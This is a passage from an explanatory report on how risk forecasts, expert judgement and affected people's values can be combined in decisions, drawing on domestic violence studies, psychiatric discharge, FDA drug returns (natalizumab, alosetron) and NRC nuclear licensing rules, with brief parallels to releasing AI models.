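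A woman's sense of safety was harder to interpret. Women who felt "somewhat safe" generally suffered repeated attacks more often than women who felt "very safe", but women who felt in danger did not. Heckert and Gondolf suggest that women who felt in danger took action, while those who felt somewhat safe did not. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their analysis also included each woman's forecast of violence, which may have accounted for some of the effect of feeling in danger.

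Henning, Holdford and colleagues (2011), in *Risk assessments by female victims of intimate partner violence*, also report that the two kinds of forecast predict better together than either alone. They examined what 728 women based their views on shortly after police arrested their partners. The women gave most weight to past violence in the relationship and the man's drinking or drug use, and little to his criminal record. Women who expected serious danger despite a low actuarial score more often described escalating violence and attacks during separations, which a score based on fixed facts could easily miss.

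A score may in turn correct the woman's view. For example, the answers on the British DASH forms often missed a man's criminal record. The victim's fear influenced officers there but predicted little. Fear differs from a forecast, though, because a frightened woman may still think an attack unlikely if her partner is in prison.

### Patients forecasting their own violence

A victim has to predict what someone else will do, whereas a psychiatric patient can be asked to predict his own behaviour. The patient knows more about his moods and intentions than any clinician, but he may have good reason to hide them.

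*The Utility of Patients' Self-Perceptions of Violence Risk* (2013) reports on 86 hospital patients with a mental disorder and a drug or alcohol problem. After talking with each patient about recent violence, anger and relationships, interviewers asked the patient to rate from 0 to 5 how concerned their therapist should be that the patient might become violent in the next two months. The ratings predicted serious violence with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 for two brief risk tools. Adding the ratings to the tools improved the forecast, but the tools did not improve on the ratings alone.

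The sample was very small. The researchers followed up only 63 of the patients, 10 of whom had committed serious violence. The gap between 0.74 and 0.59 was not statistically significant. Most of the information about violence also came from the patients, so a patient who hid his intentions at the start and his violence later would count as having predicted correctly. The researchers doubt that this explains the result, because in earlier work relatives and friends had revealed only 4% of violent incidents that patients had not.

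Patients might also be less honest if their freedom depended on the answer. These patients were talking to researchers and left hospital after about eight days on average. Martin would know that a high rating might keep him in a secure hospital for another year. In one earlier study, prisoners disclosed past crimes just as readily when they believed their answers would affect their release. But a prison may already have records of past crimes, and only Martin knows what he expects to do.

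The study also excluded people with schizophrenia, which Martin has. In *The Perspective of Forensic Inpatients With Psychotic Disorders on Protective Factors*, Kashiwagi, Yamada and colleagues (2020) found that 32 patients in a Japanese forensic ward rated their own risk lower than staff did. The patients may have had poor insight, or the staff may have been cautious, and only records of later violence could show which group was more accurate.

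A larger Dutch study gives some support for combining the two views. Van den Brink, Troquete and colleagues (2015), in *Risk assessment by client and case manager for shared decision making*, followed 201 forensic outpatients and looked for violent or criminal incidents within six months. The best forecast combined the case manager's structured judgement with the patient's own assessment of his main problems and strengths. Its AUC was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.80). When a case manager picked something as a main problem, the patient also picked it only 28% of the time. Because the patients' answers improved the forecast, some of this disagreement probably reflected things the case managers had not seen, rather than noise.

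### When should affected people forecast well?

Affected people should predict harm best when they have information that others lack. A woman who has suffered violence, for example, knows about threats that nobody reported. Cattaneo and colleagues found that women who had suffered more stalking were especially likely to expect further violence and be right. This advantage shrinks when the useful facts are in police files, or when a questionnaire has already collected what the woman knows.

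Repeated experience of a danger gives people a chance to learn its warning signs, but the evidence that this improves their predictions is weaker than one might expect. In Cattaneo and colleagues' study, neither the length of the relationship nor the duration of the abuse made much difference to the accuracy of women's predictions. Experience may help only if the warning signs are consistent and the woman can tell afterwards whether she read them correctly.

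Near outcomes should be easier to forecast than distant ones, since a person's knowledge of the present goes out of date. A man may lose his job or start drinking again within a year, and his partner cannot know this in advance. The encouraging results covered only four months in the Weisz study and two months in the study of hospital patients. But those studies also differed from the longer ones in whom they followed and how they measured violence, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of time.

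Rare harms are much harder for the people affected to predict. Roehl and colleagues' *Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Validation Study, Final Report* (2005) cites research in 11 cities on women whose partners killed them or tried to. Only about half of these women had judged their risk accurately. A woman who has been beaten for years may learn from experience when her partner is likely to beat her again, but she cannot learn this way when he is likely to kill her. Researchers can find what hundreds of such cases have in common, so a risk score has a clearer advantage here, although it will still produce many false alarms.

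The same reasoning applies to harm from AI. A delivery driver who has followed an app's routes for a year knows how often it sets deadlines that he can meet only by speeding, and can probably predict whether next month will be similar. He has no comparable basis for judging whether a new model would help someone build a biological weapon. He might die in such an attack, but that gives him no special evidence about how likely one is.

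## What can affected people decide that a forecast cannot?

Affected people can decide whether a given chance of harm is acceptable, which depends on how bad the harm would be and what they would give up to avoid it. A delivery driver who knows nothing about biological weapons can still judge how much risk he would accept in exchange for a useful AI model.

### The same forecast can support opposite decisions

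Logarithmic pooling gave a 7.6% chance that Martin would attack someone in his first month after discharge. Suppose that keeping him in hospital for that month would prevent the attack but cost him a month of freedom. Let p be the chance of an attack, H the harm it would do and B the value of the month he would lose. The hospital should keep him if the expected harm is greater than the benefit given up:

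pH > B, or equivalently p > B/H

The threshold is the benefit divided by the harm, with the value of the month set at 1. Someone who thinks an attack would be 40 times as bad as losing the month has a threshold of 2.5% and would keep Martin in hospital. Someone who thinks it would be 10 times as bad has a threshold of 10% and would discharge him. These two people can agree on the forecast of 7.6%. At that risk, the benefit equals the expected harm if an attack is about 13 times as bad as losing the month, so people need to judge whether it is better or worse than that.

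The rule assumes that restriction prevents all the harm. If it prevents only half, the thresholds double to 5% and 20%. A developer that withdraws a model may prevent very little harm if a rival offers a similar one, and withdrawal is then justified only if the harm is much more likely or much worse.

Doctors have used a similar rule since Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The threshold is the harm of treating a healthy patient, divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one. If the benefit is nine times the harm, a doctor should treat anyone with more than a 10% chance of having the disease. The rule for Martin differs slightly because he loses his month whether or not he would have attacked anyone. The earlier scam example followed the doctors' rule, since it counted no loss when a scammer was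 locked out.

Pauker and Kassirer also worked out when a doctor should order another test before deciding. Testing is worthwhile only within a range of probabilities around the threshold, because outside that range the result is too unlikely to change the decision to be worth the test. Similarly, another assessment of Martin would be little use to people with a threshold of 2.5% unless it could plausibly bring the estimate below that.

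### How can a hospital find out what people value?

The hospital could ask people how many patients like Martin they would keep for an extra month to prevent one attack. An answer of 40 implies a threshold of 2.5%. These answers are easy to collect but may be unstable. *Benefit or Harm Framing Influences People's Reported Threshold Probabilities* (Hamm, 2015) reports that people's thresholds for giving antibiotics for a sore throat depended on whether the question emphasised benefits or harms. The hospital should therefore ask the question both ways and discuss any difference.

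Most decisions involve several outcomes, and people can't usefully say whether safety matters more than usefulness unless they know how much of each is at stake. In swing weighting, they compare specific changes. Suppose a woman is choosing an epilepsy drug. The available drugs offer between a 50% and a 70% chance of a year without seizures, and between a 10% and a 2% chance of depression. She imagines a drug with the worst chance of each and decides which improvement, or "swing", she would choose first. She chooses the seizure swing, which gets 100 points, and gives the depression swing 60.

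Each percentage point of seizure control is then worth 5 points to her, and each percentage point of depression 7.5. In her view, a case of depression is therefore 1.5 times as bad as losing a year without seizures. If the drugs' depression rates differed by only one percentage point, she should give that swing 7.5 points instead of 60, although depression would be just as unpleasant. People who score outcomes by general "importance" often overlook how much the options differ.

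Some people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences. In a discrete choice experiment, researchers instead show them pairs of imaginary treatments and ask which they would choose. A statistical model then infers the value of each feature from many such choices. In the usual version, the chance that someone chooses treatment A over treatment B is:

1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

V is the total value of a treatment's features. Suppose each percentage point of seizure control adds 0.04 to V and each percentage point of depression subtracts 0.06. If A offers 10 points more seizure control and 4 points more depression than B, A's V is 0.16 higher and the model predicts that 54% of people would choose A. The ratio of 0.06 to 0.04 gives the same exchange rate of 1.5 as the swing weights.

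The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used this method to learn how much risk from weight-loss devices people with obesity would accept to lose more weight. *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss* (Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2025) used it to inform FDA decisions about ways of attaching artificial legs. *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments* (Holmes, Plumpton and colleagues, 2018) combined the chance of each outcome in trials of epilepsy drugs with the value patients placed on it.

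The usefulness of these studies is still not well established, according to *Practical guidance for engaging patients in health research*, which came out of an expert meeting that the World Health Organization helped organise. The FDA issued guidance on patient preferences in 2016, but according to *A Proposed Framework for Patient-Focused Policy*, the guidance does not explain exactly how companies should collect the data or what the agency will accept. Doctors are not a safe substitute for patients, because the two groups may value outcomes differently. *Leveraging patient experience data to guide medicines development* cites research on a blood cancer that found this, and that also found differences among patients.

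Averages can hide such differences. If half the people consulted about Martin value the harm at 10 and half at 40, the average is 25 and the threshold is 4%. The hospital would keep him, although the half who value the harm at 10 would have discharged him. Once a regulator has approved a drug, each patient can choose whether to take it, but discharging Martin or publishing an AI model's weights requires one decision for everybody.

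### When people want to change the question

A survey can measure only the outcomes researchers include in it. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report on how American agencies handle hazards, recommends an "analytic-deliberative process". Analysis means using rigorous, repeatable methods to answer factual questions. Deliberation means discussing and reflecting on the issues together. Affected people help decide what experts study, the experts report back, and the findings may raise new questions for discussion.

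For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency invited interested groups to negotiate limits on the chemicals that form when suppliers disinfect drinking water. The negotiators found that they knew too little about untreated water in different regions to compare the risks. They agreed on provisional limits, a requirement for large suppliers to collect the missing data, and a plan to reconsider the limits a few years later.

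The government planned a permanent store for nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Billions of dollars of research on storage sites failed to convince most of the state's citizens. The studies concentrated on leaks, but opponents asked two questions that more accurate leak estimates would not have answered: why the country needed a permanent store when regulators considered surface storage safe for decades, and why it should go in a state that had no nuclear power plants and already hosted nuclear weapons tests.

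The National Academies also argue that analysis cannot settle trade-offs between values, such as whether a 30% lifetime cancer risk to one person is better or worse than a 15% risk to each of two people. Both produce 0.3 expected cases, so someone who cares only about the total will be indifferent, but someone who cares about fairness may prefer to spread the risk.

The evidence that deliberation improves decisions is weak. The National Academies acknowledge that nobody had carefully evaluated many of their examples, and that success had no clear definition. Deliberation is also expensive, so they recommend standard procedures for routine decisions and more elaborate ones for new or highly controversial decisions.

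### Advice, a weight, a minimum condition or a veto

Even when we know what people value, we still have to decide how much power they should have. Suppose Martin's team wants to discharge him to a hostel. The hostel's residents might hold four kinds of power.

When residents have an **advisory** role, they tell the team what worries them, and the team decides. Their advice can improve the plan, perhaps by revealing that the hostel has no staff at night, while one body remains responsible for the whole decision. New Jersey officials used surveys and public meetings before dropping rabies vaccine for raccoons from the air, and found widespread support. But a decision-maker can ignore advice. In East Liverpool, Ohio, neighbours of a planned waste incinerator feared that the authorities would postpone the definitive risk analysis until too much money had been spent on construction for the government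 to refuse permission. The risk assessments left out several of their concerns, and test burns meant to reduce uncertainty only increased the controversy.

The team could use a numerical weight to combine the residents' valuation of an attack with Martin's, which would require it to state how much each side counts. At Florida Power Corporation, staff and an outside environmental advisory group held five rounds of discussion to help set the weights for choosing a power station site. But the choice of weight can decide the result. If Martin values the harm at 10 and the residents value it at 40, a forecast of 7.6% supports keeping him in hospital once the residents have about 11% of the weight. Weighting also allows many small gains to outweigh severe losses. A system that gave 10,000 users a benefit of 1 each would pass even if it did harm worth 50 to each of 100 other people.

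The team should give weight to the residents' judgement of how bad an attack would be, but not to their judgement of how likely it is unless they have evidence about that too. Otherwise the residents' fear could raise the estimates of both probability and harm, and the team would count it twice.

The residents could insist on a minimum condition, such as that Martin does not move in unless a nurse gives him his injections. The condition must be met however much anyone else would benefit from waiving it, so it protects a small group from being outvoted. Such conditions are hard to set. A rule that no resident may face any extra risk would prevent the hospital from discharging anyone to a hostel. A limit of 5% on the chance of an attack would block a discharge at 5.1%, however much it mattered to Martin, and permit one at 4.9% for a trivial benefit. Minimum conditions work better when they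 require a precaution that the decision-maker can provide.

One option is to give the residents a **veto**. The best argument for a veto is that nobody should impose a serious risk on people without their consent, which is why a patient may refuse a treadmill test. A veto also gives people bargaining power, since the residents could demand night staff in return for agreeing. But it fails when refusal harms someone else with an equal claim to decide. If the residents veto Martin's release and he vetoes his detention, the hospital has no permitted option. Giving only one side a veto settles the dispute in that side's favour. Vetoes therefore suit decisions that people can make separately, such as whether to take a drug. They don't suit the release of an AI model, because one person's veto would decide for everyone.

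### Do public fears reflect mistakes or values?

Giving affected people more power is less attractive if they are badly mistaken about risk. Paul Slovic, a psychologist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, disagree about how far such mistakes explain why the public and experts view risk differently.

In the late 1980s, the EPA compared the public's health concerns with those of its own experts. The public's top five included radioactive waste, radiation from nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts rated a high risk. The experts gave a high rating to indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas that was among the public's lowest concerns.

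*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) argues that the public has a richer idea of risk than experts do. Experts tend to count expected deaths, while other people also care whether a hazard is new, could cause a catastrophe, or threatens future generations. They object more when exposure is involuntary or unfairly shared, when they cannot control it, and when they dread the outcome. On this view, someone can know that nuclear power kills fewer people than coal and still reasonably object to it more.

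In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) replies that many people get the facts wrong. Slovic's own research found that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate deaths from asthma and diabetes. Sunstein attributes this partly to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. He also points out that Slovic's participants rated each hazard on a list of features the researchers gave them, such as dread and unfairness, rather than volunteering these as reasons. They may have rated a hazard badly on every feature because they already thought it was likely to kill them.

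The rankings give Sunstein some support. People ranked smoking ninth and marijuana 85th out of 90 hazards, although both are about equally voluntary. A belief that smoking kills far more people explains this more simply than a difference in dread or control. But this comparison does not show that features such as dread and control never matter.

Sunstein, following the social scientist Howard Margolis, also argues that people often overlook what they would lose under a restriction. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts considered the risk small. Many changed their minds when they learned that the schools would have to close for weeks. In terms of the threshold rule, these parents had left out B, the benefit they would give up. They could correct this omission without getting better at estimating p.

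Other cases are harder to classify. Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser asked students how much they would pay to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. According to Reason's *Fear Factor* (2011), students would pay four times as much after an emotional story about cancer. Sunstein and Zeckhauser treat this as overreaction. But the researchers had told students the probability, so the story may have changed how bad they thought cancer was. That change could be an emotional distortion or a better understanding of what cancer is like.

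Sunstein concludes that government should respond to people's values but not to their errors. He accepts that it is reasonable to give extra attention to risks that are hard to avoid, cause great suffering or fall mainly on children. He describes a test analysis in which the EPA raised the monetary value of the risk from arsenic by 7% because exposure was involuntary and hard to control. An adjustment of that size would lower a 10% threshold only to about 9.3%, so it would rarely change a decision.

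Slovic and his colleagues doubt that regulators can separate people's values from their factual beliefs. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue that people's ideas about a good society influence what they believe about the facts. For example, someone who distrusts large corporations may also think a nuclear accident more likely. If regulators dismiss that belief as a mistake, they may also dismiss the value behind it. Sunstein responds that this influence results largely from people's limited ability to process information, so it is no reason for regulators to defer to their beliefs.

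In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) acknowledge a strong argument for Sunstein's position, that expert cost-benefit analysis may protect the law from a divisive contest over whose vision of society it endorses. They leave open the difficult problem of designing procedures that respond to the public while remaining rational and respectful of different cultures.

Sunstein's division works best when experts have a tested forecast. A hospital with a well-calibrated risk score can take the probability from the score and ask affected people only about the harm. Experts' probability estimates for serious harm from frontier AI are untested, which weakens the case for dismissing the public's estimates. Either could be wrong, so the decision-maker should examine the reasons behind both.

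### Who speaks for whom?

Different groups judge the same hazards differently, so the choice of whom to ask affects the answer. Sunstein describes research in which white men rated nearly every risk lower than white women, black women and black men did. About 30% of the white men accounted for the gap, and this group tended to be richer, more educated and more conservative than most. They may have known more about the hazards or felt better protected. Experts can differ in this way too, as female toxicologists in Britain rated risks higher than their male colleagues did.

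An average can also hide who already bears the most risk. When California began ranking its environmental risks in 1992, participants asked for a committee on environmental justice. The committee argued that ranking took too little account of communities with a disproportionate share of the hazards, and the project then looked more closely at how risks were distributed. A simple statewide poll would probably have given these communities little influence, because most Californians live elsewhere.

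People who would lose the benefits of a restricted product need a voice too. The FDA had become cautious about trials of new drugs after many promising compounds turned out to have unacceptable side effects. But for people with AIDS, waiting could also be fatal. After activists and doctors became involved, the agency created faster procedures for some trials. A panel of only people injured by drugs would probably have missed the danger of waiting.

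People whom a decision has not yet affected are the hardest to represent. Future generations will live with nuclear waste but cannot take part in decisions about it. If a new AI model made an attack possible, the victims would not have known beforehand that they had a special stake in its release, nor would patients who might benefit from a medicine it helped to discover. A developer that consults only its current users will hear mostly from people who already benefit. It can appoint someone to argue for the absent groups, but those groups cannot correct or dismiss a representative who gets their interests wrong.

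Discussion can distort the views of those who attend. Sunstein warns that like-minded people tend to become more extreme after talking to one another, so a meeting of worried residents may leave them more afraid than they were at the start. Organisers can reduce this problem by including people with different interests and by collecting private answers before and after the discussion, as some expert elicitation methods do.

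Slovic believes addressing public distrust requires sharing real power with the public. Sunstein doubts this will always help, because bad news damages trust more than good news restores it, and participation may spread alarm. But people who discover that a consultation could not have changed the result have good reason to trust the next one less. Decision-makers should therefore consult people while the plan can still change, say beforehand which parts are open to change, and later explain what they changed and why they rejected other suggestions.

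## How have drug and nuclear regulators combined the three?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let at least two drugs back on the market after patients died, partly because other patients asked for them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses calculated accident risks to help decide whether a power plant's owner may relax a safety requirement. Both agencies gave scores, expert opinion and the views of affected people different roles in their decisions, rather than combining them in a single formula.

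### Natalizumab: one estimate for every patient

Multiple sclerosis damages nerve fibres in the brain and spinal cord, and relapses can leave patients more disabled. Natalizumab, which Biogen Idec sold as Tysabri, is a monthly infusion that keeps certain immune cells out of the brain. It reduced relapses by about 68% compared with a placebo, according to *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* by the FDA's Temple (2014). The FDA approved it in November 2004 on one year of data.

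Jones and Katz report in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients* that about 1,100 people with multiple sclerosis had by then taken the drug for at least a year, and that nobody in the trials had developed the brain infection that later appeared. This was weak reassurance, because if a drug harms one patient in 1,000, there is about a one-in-three chance that a group of 1,100 will contain no cases.

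The infection, progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), is usually fatal. It comes from the JC virus, which most people carry harmlessly. By February 2005 the FDA had reports of two cases, in patients who had taken natalizumab for 28 and 36 months. Biogen Idec suspended sales and trials of the drug.

The company then rechecked everyone who had been in its trials. It found no more cases among the multiple sclerosis patients, but it found a third in a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. Three cases in about 3,000 people gave a risk of 1 in 1,000. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000. This was a base rate, so it gave every patient the same risk. Few people had taken the drug long enough to show whether the risk rose over time.

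An FDA advisory committee met for two days in March 2006. Leading neurologists presented serious safety concerns, according to Wray in *PR View*. More than 40 patients came, mostly to argue for the drug's return, but the family of Anita Smith, who had died of PML, opposed it. Temple recalls that the patients knew the drug could kill them and still strongly favoured bringing it back. The committee unanimously agreed with the patients.

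The patients could tell the committee what relapses were like and what risk they would accept to avoid them. It is hard to know how much their testimony changed the vote, because the committee also had two-year results showing that the drug still worked, and there were few alternatives. Committee members disagreed about whether patients should have to try another drug first. The FDA decided that patients generally should, and let natalizumab return to the market in June 2006.

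It did so under a programme called TOUCH. Doctors have to enrol every patient and renew the authorisation every six months. Before each infusion, clinic staff go through a checklist with the patient. If any answer is a warning sign, they must withhold the drug until the prescribing doctor specifically permits it. If they don't return the checklist, the company generally sends no more of the drug for that patient. Patients advised on whether the drug should return, and each could still refuse to take it.

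### How monitoring changed the forecast

All three original patients had also taken another drug that affects the immune system, so the committee recommended using natalizumab alone. In 2008, doctors in Europe reported two new cases in patients taking only natalizumab, which showed that the restriction had not removed the risk, though it may have reduced it.

The average risk also turned out to be higher than first estimated. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports 566 confirmed cases by June 2015 and an overall risk of 3.96 per 1,000. That is about four times the 2006 estimate and above the upper limit of that estimate's confidence interval. The interval accounted for chance but not for the effect of thousands of people taking the drug for longer.

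In January 2012 the FDA cleared a blood test for antibodies to the JC virus, which show that a person has been exposed to it. The FDA (2012) published these estimates for patients who test positive:

| Time on natalizumab | No earlier immunosuppressants | Earlier immunosuppressants |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 to 24 months | Under 1 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 |
| 25 to 48 months | 4 per 1,000 | 11 per 1,000 |

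Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues (2012) estimated in *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy* that patients who test negative have a risk of at most 0.09 per 1,000, less than a hundredth of that in the highest group. The FDA warned that a negative result does not rule out PML. The test misses about 3% of people with antibodies, and people without them may catch the virus later, so doctors should consider repeating the test.

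Suppose a patient thinks PML would be 500 times as bad as losing the drug's benefits. Under the threshold rule, she should take natalizumab only if her risk is below 2 in 1,000. Her risk is below that limit by the 2006 estimate but above it by the 2015 average. It is far below the limit if she tests negative, but at least twice the limit if she tests positive and has taken the drug for three years. Her values are the same in each case, but she can't tell from an average which group she is in.

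Later research used the amount of antibody as well as its presence. A table from HALMED, Croatia's medicines agency, lists the risk of PML in the sixth year of treatment for antibody-positive patients who have not taken immunosuppressants. The risk is 0.6 per 1,000 for those with a low antibody level and 10 per 1,000 for those with a high one. *New Algorithms Improving PML Risk Stratification in MS Patients Treated With Natalizumab* combined the antibody level with how often patients relapsed and reported an AUC of 0.85. But 35 of the study's 1,307 patients developed PML, nearly seven times the usual rate, so its ranking of patients may apply to other clinics better than its probabilities do.

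Doctors and patients have acted on the test. In an Austrian registry of 1,596 patients, a positive result was the most common stated reason for stopping treatment (53.7%), according to *Real-world use of natalizumab in Austria*.

Jones and Katz, who worked in the FDA's neurology division, ended their account of TOUCH by asking, "Does it really help?" The case counts can't show whether it does, because patients stayed on the drug for longer after 2006, which would raise the number of cases even if the checklist prevented some deaths. There is also no matching group of American patients outside the programme. There is better evidence that TOUCH improved the forecast. It records everyone treated as well as everyone harmed, so the FDA can calculate rates. Jones and Katz credit this follow-up with showing that longer treatment and previous use of immunosuppressants raise the risk.

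### Alosetron: a return that patients asked for

Irritable bowel syndrome can make normal life very difficult, but it is not fatal. In February 2000, the FDA approved alosetron (Lotronex) for women with the syndrome whose main symptom is diarrhoea. The FDA says it had received 70 reports of serious harm by 10 November. Some patients had ischaemic colitis, in which a reduced blood supply damages the bowel, others had dangerous complications of constipation, and some of the patients died.

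Glaxo Wellcome, the manufacturer, withdrew the drug later that month. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Irritable Bowel Syndrome (IBS) Drug Alosetron (LOTRONEX) Withdrawn From the Market* (2001) reports that the FDA requested the withdrawal. The FDA says it had offered the company restricted distribution as an alternative.

The statistical evidence on Lotronex was poorer than on natalizumab. By March 2002, the FDA had reports of 84 cases of ischaemic colitis and 113 of serious constipation, which led to 137 hospital stays and four deaths. But California Healthline's *FDA Allows Irritable Bowel Syndrome Drug Lotronex to Return to Market* reports that the FDA had earlier concluded that the drug had probably caused 163 hospital stays and seven deaths. Neither count gives the probability of injury, because doctors don't report every injury, some of the injuries may have had other causes, and the counts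 leave out how many people took the drug.

Patients campaigned for alosetron's return through letters, e-mails, telephone calls and public testimony, as *Bowel drug to go back on market* describes. The manufacturer, by then part of GlaxoSmithKline, reopened talks with the FDA and applied in December 2001 to bring the drug back. Expert advisers recommended restricted access in April 2002, and the FDA approved this on 7 June. According to BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002), the FDA had never before allowed a drug withdrawn for safety reasons back on the market. Victor Raczkowski, an FDA official, told reporters that there had been "a lot of pressure not to do it" but that patients' demand had been strong.

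The FDA limited Lotronex to women with severe symptoms who met certain criteria. Only about 5% of people with irritable bowel syndrome have a severe form, according to the FDA's *Lotronex Tablets*, and even fewer have the severe form with diarrhoea. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that doctors who joined the programme marked prescriptions with a sticker, and that the company asked pharmacists to fill only those prescriptions. Patients had to read and sign a document about the risks.

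This narrowed the group to the people with most to gain. A woman with mild symptoms and one who cannot leave the house may face the same chance of colitis, but the second has a much better reason to accept it. The FDA divided alosetron patients mainly by benefit, rather than by risk as the later blood test did for natalizumab.

Few patients used alosetron after it returned to the market. The restrictions may have kept it from people who should not have taken it, or discouraged doctors from prescribing it to patients who would have benefited. Low use would also reduce total injuries even if the drug were just as dangerous for each user, so the total is a misleading measure of success. To judge the programme, the FDA would need the injury rate among users and some measure of the benefit lost by women who went without the drug.

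### A nuclear plant asks to relax a rule

The owner of an American nuclear plant may want to change the terms of its licence, for example to test some valves less often. In 1998 the NRC published Regulatory Guide 1.174 to explain how owners could use calculated risks to support such requests. The current version is *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018).

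A probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into steps and estimates how often each occurs. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails 1% of the time. If both fail, operators restore power too late in one case out of 20. Assuming the generators fail independently, this sequence damages the reactor core with a yearly frequency of:

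0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00000025

That is once every 4 million years. The owner now wants to test the generators less often, and expects each to fail 1.5% of the time. This change would raise the frequency by about 0.3 per million years.

But the generators may not fail independently. If contaminated fuel can disable both, and less testing raises the chance of that from 0.1% to 0.15%, the total increase is about 1.6 per million years. The NRC would treat that request differently, as the table shows. The table's figures are all per reactor per year. In a large early release, radioactive material escapes before people nearby can be protected.

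| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early releases | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Considers it only if total core damage frequency is below 1 in 10,000 and total large early releases are below 1 in 100,000 |
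| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1 million | Does not normally consider it |

A request has to satisfy the limits for both kinds of accident, but a small increase in risk is only one of five principles. The change must also:

- comply with existing regulations, unless the owner is openly seeking an exemption;
- preserve defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection in case one fails;
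- keep sufficient safety margins;
- include monitoring of its effects.

The NRC therefore does not let a very low calculated risk make up for removing a layer of protection. It values defence in depth partly because the layers may stop accidents that nobody thought to include in the calculation.

Engineers also have to judge what the model leaves out. The NRC acknowledges that current methods cannot explicitly measure how a plant's management affects its risk, although poor management could make many kinds of failure more likely. Independent reviewers examine the risk assessment, and the NRC's staff then reach their own judgement. NRC managers also consider factors that cannot be evaluated with the model, and examine requests near a boundary more closely.

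An owner may argue that a request belongs in a lower band than its number puts it in, perhaps because the calculation left out a benefit. This works like an override, but the argument has to concern something the model omitted or exaggerated. Federal probation officers often justified overrides with facts already in the score, which would not meet this requirement. The NRC also tells owners to look for omitted harms, such as extra work for the plant's operators. When owners can approve their own changes, they may not use such arguments to exceed the limits and must send those cases to the NRC.

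### Expert estimates inside the calculation

Experts can also supply numbers for the model. The NRC did this on a large scale in *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150, 1990), a study of severe accidents at five American plants. The analysts could not get every probability from past events because such accidents are so rare, so they asked experts about the issues likely to contribute most to the risk.

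This was partly a response to criticism of earlier studies. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* reports that the new process also allowed a full analysis of uncertainty, which a major 1975 reactor study had lacked. For example, if experts disagree about whether a containment building would survive an explosion, analysts can run the model with each view and show how much the result changes.

Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, report that, as safeguards, the organisers chose experts with diverse opinions, trained them to avoid common biases in estimating probabilities, and documented the results. Outside reviewers examined a second draft. The NRC records that project staff served as the panel for some issues, so those estimates were less independent.

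The result is partly expert judgement, though it may look like a purely statistical score. If a regulator later asks the same experts whether the score seems right, their answer is not an independent check, for the same reason that a nurse's forecast is not independent once she has seen the score.

### Are the nuclear figures too precise?

Nobody can directly check a frequency of 1 in a million per year, though it looks like a measurement. Adding that much risk to each of 100 reactors would cause one extra core damage accident every 10,000 years on average.

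The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* argues that plant risk assessments are incomplete and inaccurate. It describes a backup system that was highly reliable on paper but much less so in practice. It criticises the NRC for letting owners cut tests and inspections based on these assessments, and calls for a halt to the practice until the faults are corrected.

The NRC's guide partly addresses this criticism. It treats the boundaries as approximate, asks owners to show that reasonable changes in assumptions would not alter the conclusion, and does not let any single analysis determine the decision. Owners must also monitor the equipment after a change. Monitoring can catch the kind of error the Union of Concerned Scientists describes, because generators are started often enough for owners to count the failures, but it cannot reveal an accident sequence that the model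 omits. The guide's safeguards are therefore a convincing answer for individual parts of a plant, but less so for its total risk.

### Why patients have more say than a plant's neighbours

People who live near a reactor have less say than patients who take natalizumab, though there may be reason to give them more. A patient gets the drug's benefit, bears most of its risk and can refuse it. Residents cannot each choose how often the owner tests the reactor's valves, and much of the benefit may go to the owner.

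In a 1986 policy, the NRC set how much risk from a nuclear plant is acceptable, and it applies the same standard nationally. It aims to keep the risk from a plant to 0.1% of the other risks people face. If someone's yearly chance of dying in other accidents were 5 in 10,000, a plant could add 5 in 10 million. The limits in the table come from these goals. In effect, they are a minimum condition that regulators have set on the public's behalf.

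The public can comment on licence changes, but few people may comment on technical rules. The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285* lists one organisation that commented on the draft of the 2018 guide during a consultation of about six weeks. That does not show that everyone else agreed, since few residents could assess a 50-page guide to risk calculations. A national limit does give small communities the same protection as large ones without their having to campaign for it.

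The FDA hears directly from patients, but those who attend may not be typical. Patients who did well on a drug have a reason to travel to a hearing, and the FDA cannot hear from patients who died from it. Manufacturers also fund some patient groups, so a regulator should ask speakers who supports them and who paid for their travel. Funding can affect which patients the regulator hears from, even though it doesn't make their accounts false. Surveying a representative sample of patients would help correct for this.

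### Did the FDA act too slowly?

Alosetron was off the market for about 18 months and natalizumab for about 16. The delay mattered to patients with few other options. The FDA's 2002 list of questions about alosetron included one about why the process had taken so long.

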